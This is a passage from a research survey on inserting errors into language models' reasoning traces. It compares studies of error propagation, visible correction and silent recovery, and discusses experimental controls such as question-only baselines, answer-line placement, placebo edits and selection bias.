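| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 usually showed its corrections, while the other two models rarely did. An experimenter who counted only visible corrections would conclude that Claude 3 Opus rarely repairs errors, even though it gave the correct answer at least two thirds of the time.

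The Llama 3 results also give a lower limit on repair. The model answered wrongly on 68% of traces after the small error and on 21% after the large one. The traces were identical up to the edited number, so L, the share of answers that would follow an edit without repair, should be the same for both. If the wrong answers came from following the edit, L was at least 0.68. Setting L(1 − R) equal to 0.21 then gives an R of at least about 0.7, which means the model repaired at least about 70% of the large errors that would otherwise have changed its answer, nearly always without a visible correction. An experimenter who had tried only the large error would have seen few changed answers and might have concluded that the trace hardly mattered.

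### Signs that the trace contains mistakes

The second experiment tested whether models recover more often when the context contains signs that a mistake is likely. In one condition, the researchers replaced ten random non-digit characters in the text before the error. This left the logic of the trace unchanged, but all three models recovered more often.

With the typing errors, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from 62–70%, depending on the dataset, to at least 98%, while its visible corrections fell to about 1% or less. The errors may have led the model to distrust the whole trace and solve the problem from the question, but this can't be confirmed from recoveries the model didn't explain. GPT-4's recovery rate rose by 5 to 13 percentage points and Llama 3's by 5 to 10. Software that garbles a few letters while making an edit could therefore raise the recovery rate by accident.

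In the other condition, the researchers left the text clean and changed the prompt to "Let's think step by step, being careful to notice and fix any mistakes." This raised total recoveries slightly for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and made no detectable difference for Llama 3. The effect on what the models wrote was clearer, with Claude 3 Opus making visible corrections in 12% to 17% of cases, up from 2% to 4%. Its unexplained recoveries fell on three of the four datasets.

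### Evidence for the right value

The third experiment tested only GPT-4 and varied how much evidence it had for the correct number. A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, such as writing "4 boxes" when the question mentions 3. A calculation error changes a result where it first appears, such as the 36 in "3 × 12 = 36". A propagated calculation error also changes the next appearance of that result, so the trace seems consistent. The table gives GPT-4's recovery rates, with visible corrections in brackets.

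| Error | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99% (73%) | 97% (67%) | 98% (68%) | 95% (58%) |
| Calculation | 78% (68%) | 74% (51%) | 77% (55%) | 79% (52%) |
| Propagated calculation | 33% (25%) | 53% (16%) | 54% (14%) | 26% (13%) |

The model can fix a copying error by looking back at the earlier number. To fix a calculation error, it has to redo the calculation, and if the wrong result appears twice, the model also has a reason to trust it. Part of the difference between errors that appear once and errors that appear twice may come from the choice of steps, though, because an error can be propagated only if the trace uses the number at least twice.

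GPT-4 sometimes repaired an error only partially. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The edited trace twice gave Samantha $123 instead of $125. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to calculate that Daisy had $173, but then used $125 for Samantha in the final sum. It answered $398. The correct total is $400, and using $123 throughout would have given $396. Classifying this answer as simple propagation of the error would miss the partial repair.

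### Do the two kinds of recovery have different causes?

Psychologists call it a dissociation when one manipulation affects two behaviours differently, and they treat it as evidence that different mechanisms produce the behaviours. Yee and colleagues apply this argument to language models. When the errors were larger, for example, GPT-4 made more visible corrections and fewer unexplained recoveries. The researchers conclude that the models have two modes of reasoning, and that the written text fully captures only one of them.

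The results show that the two kinds of recovery respond to different conditions, so experimenters should count them separately. The results are weaker evidence that the two kinds come from different mechanisms. Some of GPT-4's pattern follows from arithmetic, since a model that visibly corrects 81% of errors can recover in other ways from at most the remaining 19%. A single mechanism could also explain the pattern, if the model uses the right value without comment after a slight mismatch and points out only an obvious one.

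Claude 3 Opus fits that explanation less well. Typing errors raised its recovery rate to almost 100% but nearly eliminated its visible corrections. The instruction to fix mistakes made visible corrections more common, but it may have changed only what the model wrote about errors, not how it detected them.

The paper's summary also overstates the contrast by reporting that whatever increased one kind of recovery decreased the other. Larger errors increased both kinds in Llama 3, and GPT-4 made more recoveries of both kinds after copying errors than after calculation errors.

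### Who seems to have made the mistake

Models also treat an error differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. The study's main measure is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

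Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in its own reply. The ratio is 0.35, so the blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, not the share of its own errors that a model misses, so a model with accuracies of 8% and 2.8% would also have a blind spot of 65%.

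The models could evidently fix many of these errors but didn't when the errors were in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui suggests that training data is the cause. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas in two large collections of text from reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

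Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On GSM8K problems, the blind spot was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13% for a version of the same base model trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of traces did slightly better when the error was in its own reply.

An error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to start again, so Tsui limits his claim to the effect of conversational role, and it does not follow that models simply trust whatever they have written. When von Recum and colleagues had reasoning models continue each other's edited traces, the original author hardly mattered. QwQ-32B, a strong model, gave mostly correct continuations for 97% to 99% of problems whoever had written the trace, and a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model did so for 65% to 68%.

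Authorship may matter more when models judge a finished piece of work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models, including reasoning models, rated the same output as more correct when it appeared to be their own.

### Whole passages of bad reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, replaced the start of a model's thinking with a passage from elsewhere, then let the model continue. The passage either rambled without content, solved an unrelated question, solved a slightly altered version of the right question, or reached a wrong answer to the right question. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using problems in mathematics, science and coding.

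Accuracy fell after every type of passage, by up to 92% of its original level. Yet when asked whether the same passages were helpful, most models easily recognized the rambling and the unrelated solutions as unhelpful. Recognizing bad reasoning was therefore not enough to make the models abandon it.

Larger models were no better at recovering from a short unrelated passage, and often worse. After the first tenth of a solution to an unrelated problem, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, it had continued solving the unrelated problem. In 29, it had checked its work at least once, but only the details of the wrong problem.

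An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions and full-length solutions to altered questions raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

### Model size and the type of edit

Larger models usually do better when the partial solution contains a single arithmetic error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and tested each of five kinds of edit on 100 problems. When one equation had a wrong result, average accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2 lost 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none.

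The study fits a line relating robustness to model size, but the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are mostly guesses, so the slope is uncertain. The small models' losses are too large for this uncertainty to affect the general pattern.

The size of the errors also varied. In one published example, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54, which is off by 2, and carried it into a wrong answer. In another, Gemini 3 Flash called 40 − 7 = 89, which is off by 56, a typo. The models responded differently, but the second error was much easier to notice. The models also received the trace as a partial solution to complete, which may have made them more likely to check it.

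The other four edits each reduced average accuracy by less than 9 points, but some of them could not have misled a model in the same way. Adding irrelevant details left the correct steps in place. Changing units kept the arithmetic valid, so a model that answered 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes had given the same length of time. Aravindan and Kejriwal urge caution about the unit results because many questions didn't specify a unit. High accuracy after such edits is weak evidence that a model can repair errors.

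### Why recovery rates differ between studies

These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found after most of their edits. Yang and colleagues tested some of the same models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but on very different tasks.

von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step and kept the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had good work to return to. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model's own reasoning was absent from the start, and a full wrong solution could end by assuring the reader that its answer was correct. This is the same kind of difference as the one between GPT-4's calculation errors and propagated errors, on a larger scale.

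The choice of questions widened the gap. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model in the study had solved. Yang and colleagues needed wrong solutions, so they used problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed at least once in five attempts, which favours harder problems. The scoring also differed. Under the majority measure, a problem counts as recovered if at least five of eight continuations are correct, so a model that recovers in only 63% of continuations could in principle score 100%.

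Tsui's blind spot is a ratio, so a model can have a large one and still recover often. He measured a blind spot of 41% for Claude Sonnet 4, which would allow the model to recover from up to 59% of errors in its own replies. Recovery also depends on the type of task. Jia and Mu found that self-correction was common in judgements about language, such as recognizing sarcasm, and close to zero in multistep arithmetic.

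None of these figures estimates how often models fix the mistakes they make naturally. Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if the user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Phan and colleagues also found that models rarely recovered when their thinking went wrong without any edit. These results don't prove that inserted errors are unusually easy to fix, because a natural error that survives to the end is one the model has already missed.

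### Choosing an error for a test

For measuring whether the answer depends on a step, a small calculation error is a sensible default. It is less conspicuous than a large error, and the correct result does not appear earlier in the text for the model to copy. The other types are better suited to other questions:

| Error | Chance of repair | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error of 1 to 3 | Moderate, but varies widely between models | Testing whether the answer follows a particular step |
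| Large calculation error | High | Testing whether the model notices obvious mistakes |
| Copying error | Very high in GPT-4 | Testing whether the model checks its trace against the question |
| Calculation error repeated in later text | Lower | Testing reliance on a stretch of the trace |
| Wrong or unrelated passage at the start | Often low | Testing whether the model can abandon a bad approach |

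An error that the model seldom repairs gives a tighter lower bound on L. The repeated error is therefore useful, but it tests several pieces of text at once, so it can't show which of them the model used.

An experimenter who wants to know what happens after ordinary mistakes should imitate those mistakes. Yee and colleagues found that only 7 of 74 faulty traces GPT-4 had written without any edit contained a calculation error that carried forward. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) first studied the mistakes small models make in four-digit multiplication, then reproduced typical ones, such as adding a carry when a column sums to 9, omitting one when it sums to 10, or writing a digit that is off by one or two.

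Comparing a small and a large error at the same step of the same traces is also useful. If the model answers wrongly much more often after the small error, the difference between the two wrong-answer rates gives a minimum repair rate for the large one, even when the model never mentions a correction. This was the case for Llama 3.

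## Ruling out other explanations for the result

Even with a well-chosen error, a high recovery rate may not be due to repair. The model might have solved the question without any trace, or copied its answer from a later line that the experimenter left in place. The questions might be unrepresentative, and some answers would have changed even without an edit. The experimenter should check for each of these before interpreting the rate.

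### Whether the model needs the trace

Question-only accuracy is how often the model answers correctly when it sees the question without a reasoning trace. If a model can answer 31 from the egg question alone, it will probably answer 31 after almost any edit, so the unchanged answer shows little about how it uses the trace.

A 2026 protocol for corruption tests turns this into a condition that a model must meet before anyone interprets its results. Let F be the model's accuracy with the full, unedited trace, and Q its question-only accuracy on the same questions. The condition is

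F − Q > 0, with p < 0.05 in a paired test

A paired test uses only the questions that the model gets right with the trace or without it, but not both. Suppose a model gets 17 of 20 questions right with the trace and 9 right without it. Nine questions are right only with the trace, and one is right only without it. If the trace made no difference, each of those ten questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time, so the model meets the condition. On an easier set, it might get 19 right with the trace and 17 without, with the four disagreements split 3 to 1. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time, so the experimenter has no good evidence that the model needs the trace.

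On 60 synthetic problems, the small model Phi-3-mini got 80% right with the trace and 23% without it, easily meeting the condition. Qwen 2.5-3B got 18% right with the trace and 8% without it, which did not meet the condition (p = 0.18). The trace may still have helped Qwen, because a test on 60 problems can easily miss a difference of ten points.

Meeting the condition shows that the trace helps on average, but the model may be able to solve some questions without it. The larger Qwen 2.5-32B could answer 30 of 100 GSM8K questions with no trace, so the analysis is worth repeating on the other 70. A model may also need the trace as a whole but not the step under test. If it can't solve the full problem without writing out its reasoning but can multiply 3 by 12, it can recompute that product and bypass an edit to it. Asking for the intermediate result on its own would show whether the model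 can do this.

When the model may keep writing after the edit, question-only accuracy is too low a baseline, because the model could write a whole new solution from the question. Its accuracy when it writes a fresh trace is a better baseline. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) uses this baseline for unedited traces that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers cut each trace at ten points, sampled 16 continuations from each cut, and compared the success rates with that of fresh traces. In the traces they show, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low.

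Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes shows what can go wrong without a question-only control. It scored a model as less faithful the more often its answer stayed the same without a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models. Some very small models also scored as highly unfaithful, even though they did no better than guessing. They tended to pick the same letter whatever the question was, so adding a trace rarely changed their answer.

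To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, measured how often a model without a trace picked the same letter, and divided the original score by this rate. Suppose two models both keep their answer in 80% of cases. A weak model that repeats its letter 80% of the time after shuffling scores 0.80 / 0.80 = 1. A capable model follows the right option to its new letter, so it might repeat its letter only 32% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.32 = 2.5.

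Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score, but only 2.5% in the uncorrected score. Bentham and colleagues therefore warned against using the measure to assess faithfulness. Some of the correlation probably comes from the correction itself, because a model that usually answers correctly will rarely choose the same letter after the answer options are shuffled, which makes the divisor small. Their warning still applies to the original measure, which cannot distinguish between a model needing a trace and using one.

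### Where the trace states its answer

Many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 31". If the model copies that line, a test that corrupts different parts of the trace will show the largest effect at the end, regardless of where the model used the reasoning.

The experiments behind the 2026 protocol tested this on GSM8K. With the answer line in place, Qwen 2.5-3B got 97% of questions right. Corrupting the beginning or middle of the trace made almost no difference, but corrupting the end lowered accuracy by 76 points, to 21%. When the experimenter removed only the answer line, corrupting the end lowered accuracy by just 4 points. Corrupting the middle now had the largest effect, a drop of about 6 points.

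The model could answer only 6% of the questions without a trace, so these small losses don't show that it ignored its trace. It needed most of the trace but could tolerate damage to any single part, either by repairing the damage or by working from the parts that remained. The format experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Removing the answer line can also create new problems. For Qwen 2.5-7B, it lowered accuracy on undamaged traces from 61% to 27%, leaving much less room for a corruption to lower it further. Among the 76 questions that the model got right in both formats, corrupting the end lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 without it. Those 76 are a selected group, but selection is unlikely to explain such a large difference. When the experimenter instead replaced the answer line with a sentence that included "Let me verify this computation",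 the same model gave the right number with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence mostly avoided this error.

In the conflicting-answer test, the experimenter keeps the correct steps but changes the last line to a wrong answer. In the egg example, the trace would read "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is 29." A model that relies on the steps should answer 31, and one that copies the last line should answer 29.

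| Model | Question-only accuracy | Gave the correct answer | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 6% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 27% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 30% | 94% | 1% |

Not all the rates are comparable, because some runs used a more forceful closing line. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B also counts answers with the wrong sign, such as −29 for 29. Without those, it falls to 30%, although the model never gave the correct answer. With the same questions and ordinary closing line, the Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. The decline at 32B doesn't depend on the questions the model could answer without a trace, since it followed the wrong answer on only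 1.4% of the other 70.

A model can give the right answer without repairing the error if the trace still ends with a correct answer line. When the steps were wrong but the answer line was right, Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly in 95% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 99%. An experimenter who changed an early step and left the answer line in place would report an almost perfect recovery rate for both. Deleting everything after the edit prevents this mistake. Tests that hold the later text fixed need another safeguard, such as removing the answer line or changing it to match the error.

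The full protocol has three parts:

1. Check that accuracy with the trace is significantly higher than question-only accuracy.
2. Record where each trace states its final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report the results for all three.

The experimenter then repeats the test without the answer line. If a different part of the trace becomes the most sensitive, the placement of the answer caused the first result.

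The evidence for this protocol comes from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly given finished traces with a standard closing line. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong closing line about as often on its own traces (69%) as on traces supplied to it, so who wrote the trace probably isn't the main reason for the effect. But the effect nearly vanished at 32B, and nobody has shown that it occurs in the much longer, less regular traces of today's leading reasoning models. The protocol also can't distinguish repair from bypass.

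The result also depends on whether the model continues from its own trace or receives the trace in a new request. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write a trace from an altered passage, such as one with a wrong birthplace. They then supplied the original passage and asked for the answer. When gpt-oss-20b continued from its own thinking, it followed the passage rather than the trace in 24% of cases. When it received the same trace in a new request, it did so in 78%. Across three models and two sets of questions, the difference was 30 to 61 percentage points. Deleting the trace reduced accuracy by similar amounts under both methods, so a deletion test would not have revealed the difference.

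In two of the three models, most of the gap came from the order of the text, because the new request placed the passage after the trace. An editing test should therefore request the answer in the same way in every condition. Otherwise, a change in the request can look like an effect of the edit.

### Keeping only traces that ended correctly

Editing tests often use only traces that ended in the right answer, including the tests by Yee and colleagues, von Recum and colleagues, and Jia and Mu. This filter makes recovery measurable, but it limits the result to questions the model can already solve. The model may respond differently to edits on other questions.

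Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive exactly how far the filter moves a result. Let C = 1 if the model's original answer is correct, and A = 1 if its answer after the edit is the one the edit implies. Both are otherwise 0. The rate across all questions is the average of A, written E[A]. Among the questions that the model first got right, it is

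E[AC] / P(C = 1)

because the product AC equals 1 only when A and C are both 1. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives

gap = E[AC] / P(C = 1) − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1)) / P(C = 1)

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After the edit, its answer changes as implied on 42 of those 60 and on 12 of the other 40. That is 54% of all questions and 70% of those the model first got right. The covariance between getting a question right at first and changing the answer as implied is 0.42 − 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.096, and dividing it by 0.60 gives the gap of 0.16, or 16 points. The gap disappears if these two outcomes are uncorrelated, or if the model gets every question right at first, so that the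 filter removes nothing.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on generated arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into later ones. These are the counts for their largest run, 1,000 problems given to the model GLM-5.3:

| | Answer changed as implied | Answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

GLM-5.3's answer changed as implied in 507 cases (50.7%) across all the problems, and in 299 (58.1%) of the 515 problems it first got right. The gap is 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but the intervals for the first two included zero. Problems with fewer operations were easier both before and after the change, and differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, leaving the rest unexplained.

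Pan and Pan, however, changed the problem rather than the model's own trace. They replaced one line of the problem with a given value, then had the model solve the new problem from the beginning. In the egg example, they would tell the model that the boxes hold 38 eggs in total. A model that can solve the original problem can usually solve the changed one, so we would expect a positive gap.

The same algebra applies to edited traces, but the 7.4-point figure does not, and even the direction of the effect could differ. The questions a model gets right tend to be easier, and a model is more likely to repair or bypass an edit on easy questions. Keeping only correct traces could therefore lower the share of answers that follow the edit and make the model look less dependent on its reasoning than it would across all questions.

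Pan and Pan recommend using every trace whenever the experimenter can work out which answer the edit implies. That is possible when measuring propagation, because a model can follow an inserted error whether or not its first answer was right. A recovery rate still has to be limited to questions the model first answered correctly, and papers should report the model's original accuracy alongside it so that readers can see how many questions this filter removed. Papers should also state their selection rule, since Pan and Pan found several different rules in a review of 18 papers, including one that kept questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, whether or not that answer was right.

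The filter has another effect when models sample their answers at random. Suppose a model always gets 50 questions right and gets another 50 right half the time. A single run yields about 75 correct traces. If the experimenter reruns those 75 questions from the beginning without editing anything, only about 62 or 63 answers will be correct. Roughly 17% of the answers change because the filter kept some lucky first attempts.

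### Answers that change without an edit

To measure this variation, the experimenter needs to have the model continue from the unedited trace as well, cut at the same point and run the same number of times. In the egg example, if 45% of the continuations from "3 × 12 = 38" and 15% of those from "3 × 12 = 36" end in a wrong answer, the edit raised the error rate by 30 percentage points, not 45.

A single pair of runs can't show whether an edit changed the result. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes the same argument about a model playing a game, where a replay that succeeds after a fix might have succeeded without it. The researchers restore the game and the conversation to a chosen point, then run ten continuations with the fix and ten without it, all with the same token limit. They also write down the outcomes and decision rules in advance so they can't choose a favourable measure later.

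Ten edited and ten unedited runs can reveal only a large effect at one point in a trace. If six edited continuations fail and three unedited ones do, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. An editing test can combine results from hundreds of questions, but it should treat the continuations of one trace as a group, because they are not independent evidence about how the model behaves on other questions.

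Models also correct themselves without any intervention. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) let two models continue from points where their current answer was wrong. The Qwen3 model reached the right answer in 26.6% of continuations and the DeepSeek model in 18.9%. Continuing from a right answer sometimes led to a wrong one. Some recoveries after an edit may therefore occur because further writing can change the answer anyway, not because the model responded to the inserted error.

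Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of this variation. At that setting, the model always chooses the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so in theory the same input should give the same output. But computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the output may change too.

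Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts processed at once). With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across these set-ups of about 9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set of problems. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, the variation almost disappeared on both.

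Small differences in the text are much more common than differences in accuracy. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. Many of those outputs may still have reached the same answer. Changing the batch size can also change the text. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one output changed from the 58th token onward when the system processed eight copies of the prompt together, but not when it processed 32 or 128.

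An experimenter who runs the original traces on one machine and the edited ones on another could mistake differences between the machines for an effect of the edit. Running both conditions on the same system with the same settings is safer. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with many runs if there is enough computing power, and FP32 for a single greedy run. Commercial services often don't let users control these details. Pan and Pan used greedy decoding through such services, and when one returned different responses to the same request, they kept the first.

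### Edits that keep the meaning

Unedited reruns measure random variation but not the effect of inserting unfamiliar text into the trace. The model might react to changes in style, spacing or number format rather than to the error. A placebo edit tests for this by changing the text but not its meaning, for instance by replacing "3 × 12 = 36" with "12 × 3 = 36".

Suppose the answer changes in 4% of unedited reruns, 7% of runs with a placebo edit and 25% of runs with the inserted error. Random variation accounts for about 4 points, the disturbance from editing for about 3, and the error for about 18. Without the two controls, the experimenter would attribute all 25 points to the error. The subtraction is only approximate, because an odd phrase may change how the model responds to a wrong number.

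The placebo should go through the same process as the real edit. If a language model inserts the errors, the same model should write the placebos, at the same positions and with changes of similar length. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this principle to images. The researchers gave their image-editing model some pictures with an instruction to preserve the content, then compared the results with the originals to find any differences the editing process had introduced.

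*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) provides a usable method for text. It prompts a language model to paraphrase a trace up to roughly the halfway point, leave the rest unchanged, and keep the formatting, including the spaces, as close to the original as possible. But rewriting half the trace is far too much for a test that changes one number. It could also remove expressions of doubt and so lower the repair rate, as in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues. A placebo that rewrites only the edited step and keeps any words of doubt avoids most of this problem.

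The placebo and the real edit should also use the same questions. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) made this comparison with a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of text. For each of 345 problems, the researchers made one premise change that preserved the answer and another that altered it. At the end of training, the model got 96.8% right after the answer-preserving changes and 20.9% after the answer-altering ones, so its errors were not a general reaction to edited premises. But the researchers note that a model could score well on the answer-preserving edits by ignoring them, so a high score on a placebo doesn't show that the model read the new text.

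## Sorting the results into propagation, open correction and silent recovery

The quickest way to score an editing test is to count how many answers change, but this count combines different behaviours. Suppose models A and B both keep the correct answer in 70 of 100 edited traces, but model A points out the error in 65 of those 70 and model B never mentions it. They get the same score, even though model A evidently read the edited step and model B may or may not have used it. Of each model's other 30 answers, some follow the inserted error and others may be wrong for unrelated reasons.

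### Labelling a continuation

The experimenter can label each continuation by checking the final answer first and then the text. In the egg example, the model continues from the edited line "3 × 12 = 38", which would lead to an answer of 33.

| What the model writes next | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "38 − 5 = 33" | 33 | Propagation |
| "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so 36 − 5 = 31" | 31 | Open correction |
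| "36 − 5 = 31" | 31 | Silent recovery |
| "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so 36 − 5 = 29" | 29 | Failed correction |
| "12 − 5 = 7" | 7 | Other wrong answer |
| Nothing, or text without an answer | None | Unclear |

These labels describe what the model wrote, not why it wrote it. In particular, "silent recovery" covers both silent repair and bypass.

The length of the continuation can also suggest that the model reacted to an error, even where its answer stayed the same. When von Recum and colleagues added a wrong step to the traces of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the traces became about 10% longer than the originals. When they added a correct step written by another model, the traces grew by only 1%.

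### A large test with three labels

Jia and Mu ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They kept the 7,691 of 11,390 questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They then edited one step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

They used seven kinds of edit. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right answer, reversed a conclusion, inserted a misleading analogy, or denied a factual claim. One edit replaced a step about mitochondria with the statement that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus, another part of the cell.

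This produced 21,238 labelled continuations. Jia and Mu's three labels are silent bypass (called silent recovery below), self-correction and error propagation. They count every wrong final answer as error propagation, including answers that the edit doesn't imply. The table gives their results for Gemma and two comparison models, with the labels from their main procedure.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before editing | Silent recovery | Self-correction | Propagation |
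|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
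| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

One Llama result shows why the "unclear" label is useful. When Jia and Mu inserted confident wrong statements into Llama's GSM8K traces, the model wrote nothing in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the statement as a final answer. They labelled these empty continuations as propagation but left them out of their main figures because the model had not reasoned with the error.

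### Propagation on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu conclude that errors propagate more often when the task is harder for the model. They regard the variation within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, because every question has four options and they applied the same five edits to all subjects. The edits led to a wrong answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where Gemma got 93% of questions right, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where it got 36% right.

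The comparison between GSM8K and the other tasks is less clean, because GSM8K alone received numerical edits. Jia and Mu therefore tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on some harder tasks. For arithmetic, this gives a two-by-two comparison of propagation rates in Gemma:

| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edits | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edits | 6.5% | 18.6% |

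With numerical edits, propagation was about 16 times as common on the harder task, but part of that ratio comes from the mixture of edits. The easier task's 3.9% rate combines 2.6% for swapped operators with 8.6% for changed numbers. If an operator swap turns "5 + 3 = 8" into "5 − 3 = 8", the model can still carry the correct result forward.

A separate test of edit size allows a closer comparison between tasks, because the same edit was applied to both. When Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, the error propagated in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. When they doubled the number, the rates were 5.9% and 66.4%. Difficulty still makes a very large difference, with errors propagating about 11 times as often on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K.

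The kind of edit matters too, at least on some tasks. On multistep arithmetic, numerical edits propagated over three times as often as text edits. On counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions, numerical edits propagated in 16.2% and 18.9% of cases, slightly less often than text edits. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number does little damage when the task doesn't depend on arithmetic.

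They also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and found that difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance and the type of edit for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a model fits the data, and these percentages are shares of the improvement in fit, not of all the variation in the results. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that difficulty, edit type and their interaction together removed only about 11% of the total deviance, so the model is missing most of what determines whether a particular edit propagates.

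A very different result on GSM8K suggests that the way researchers construct the edit may be part of the explanation. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued from there.

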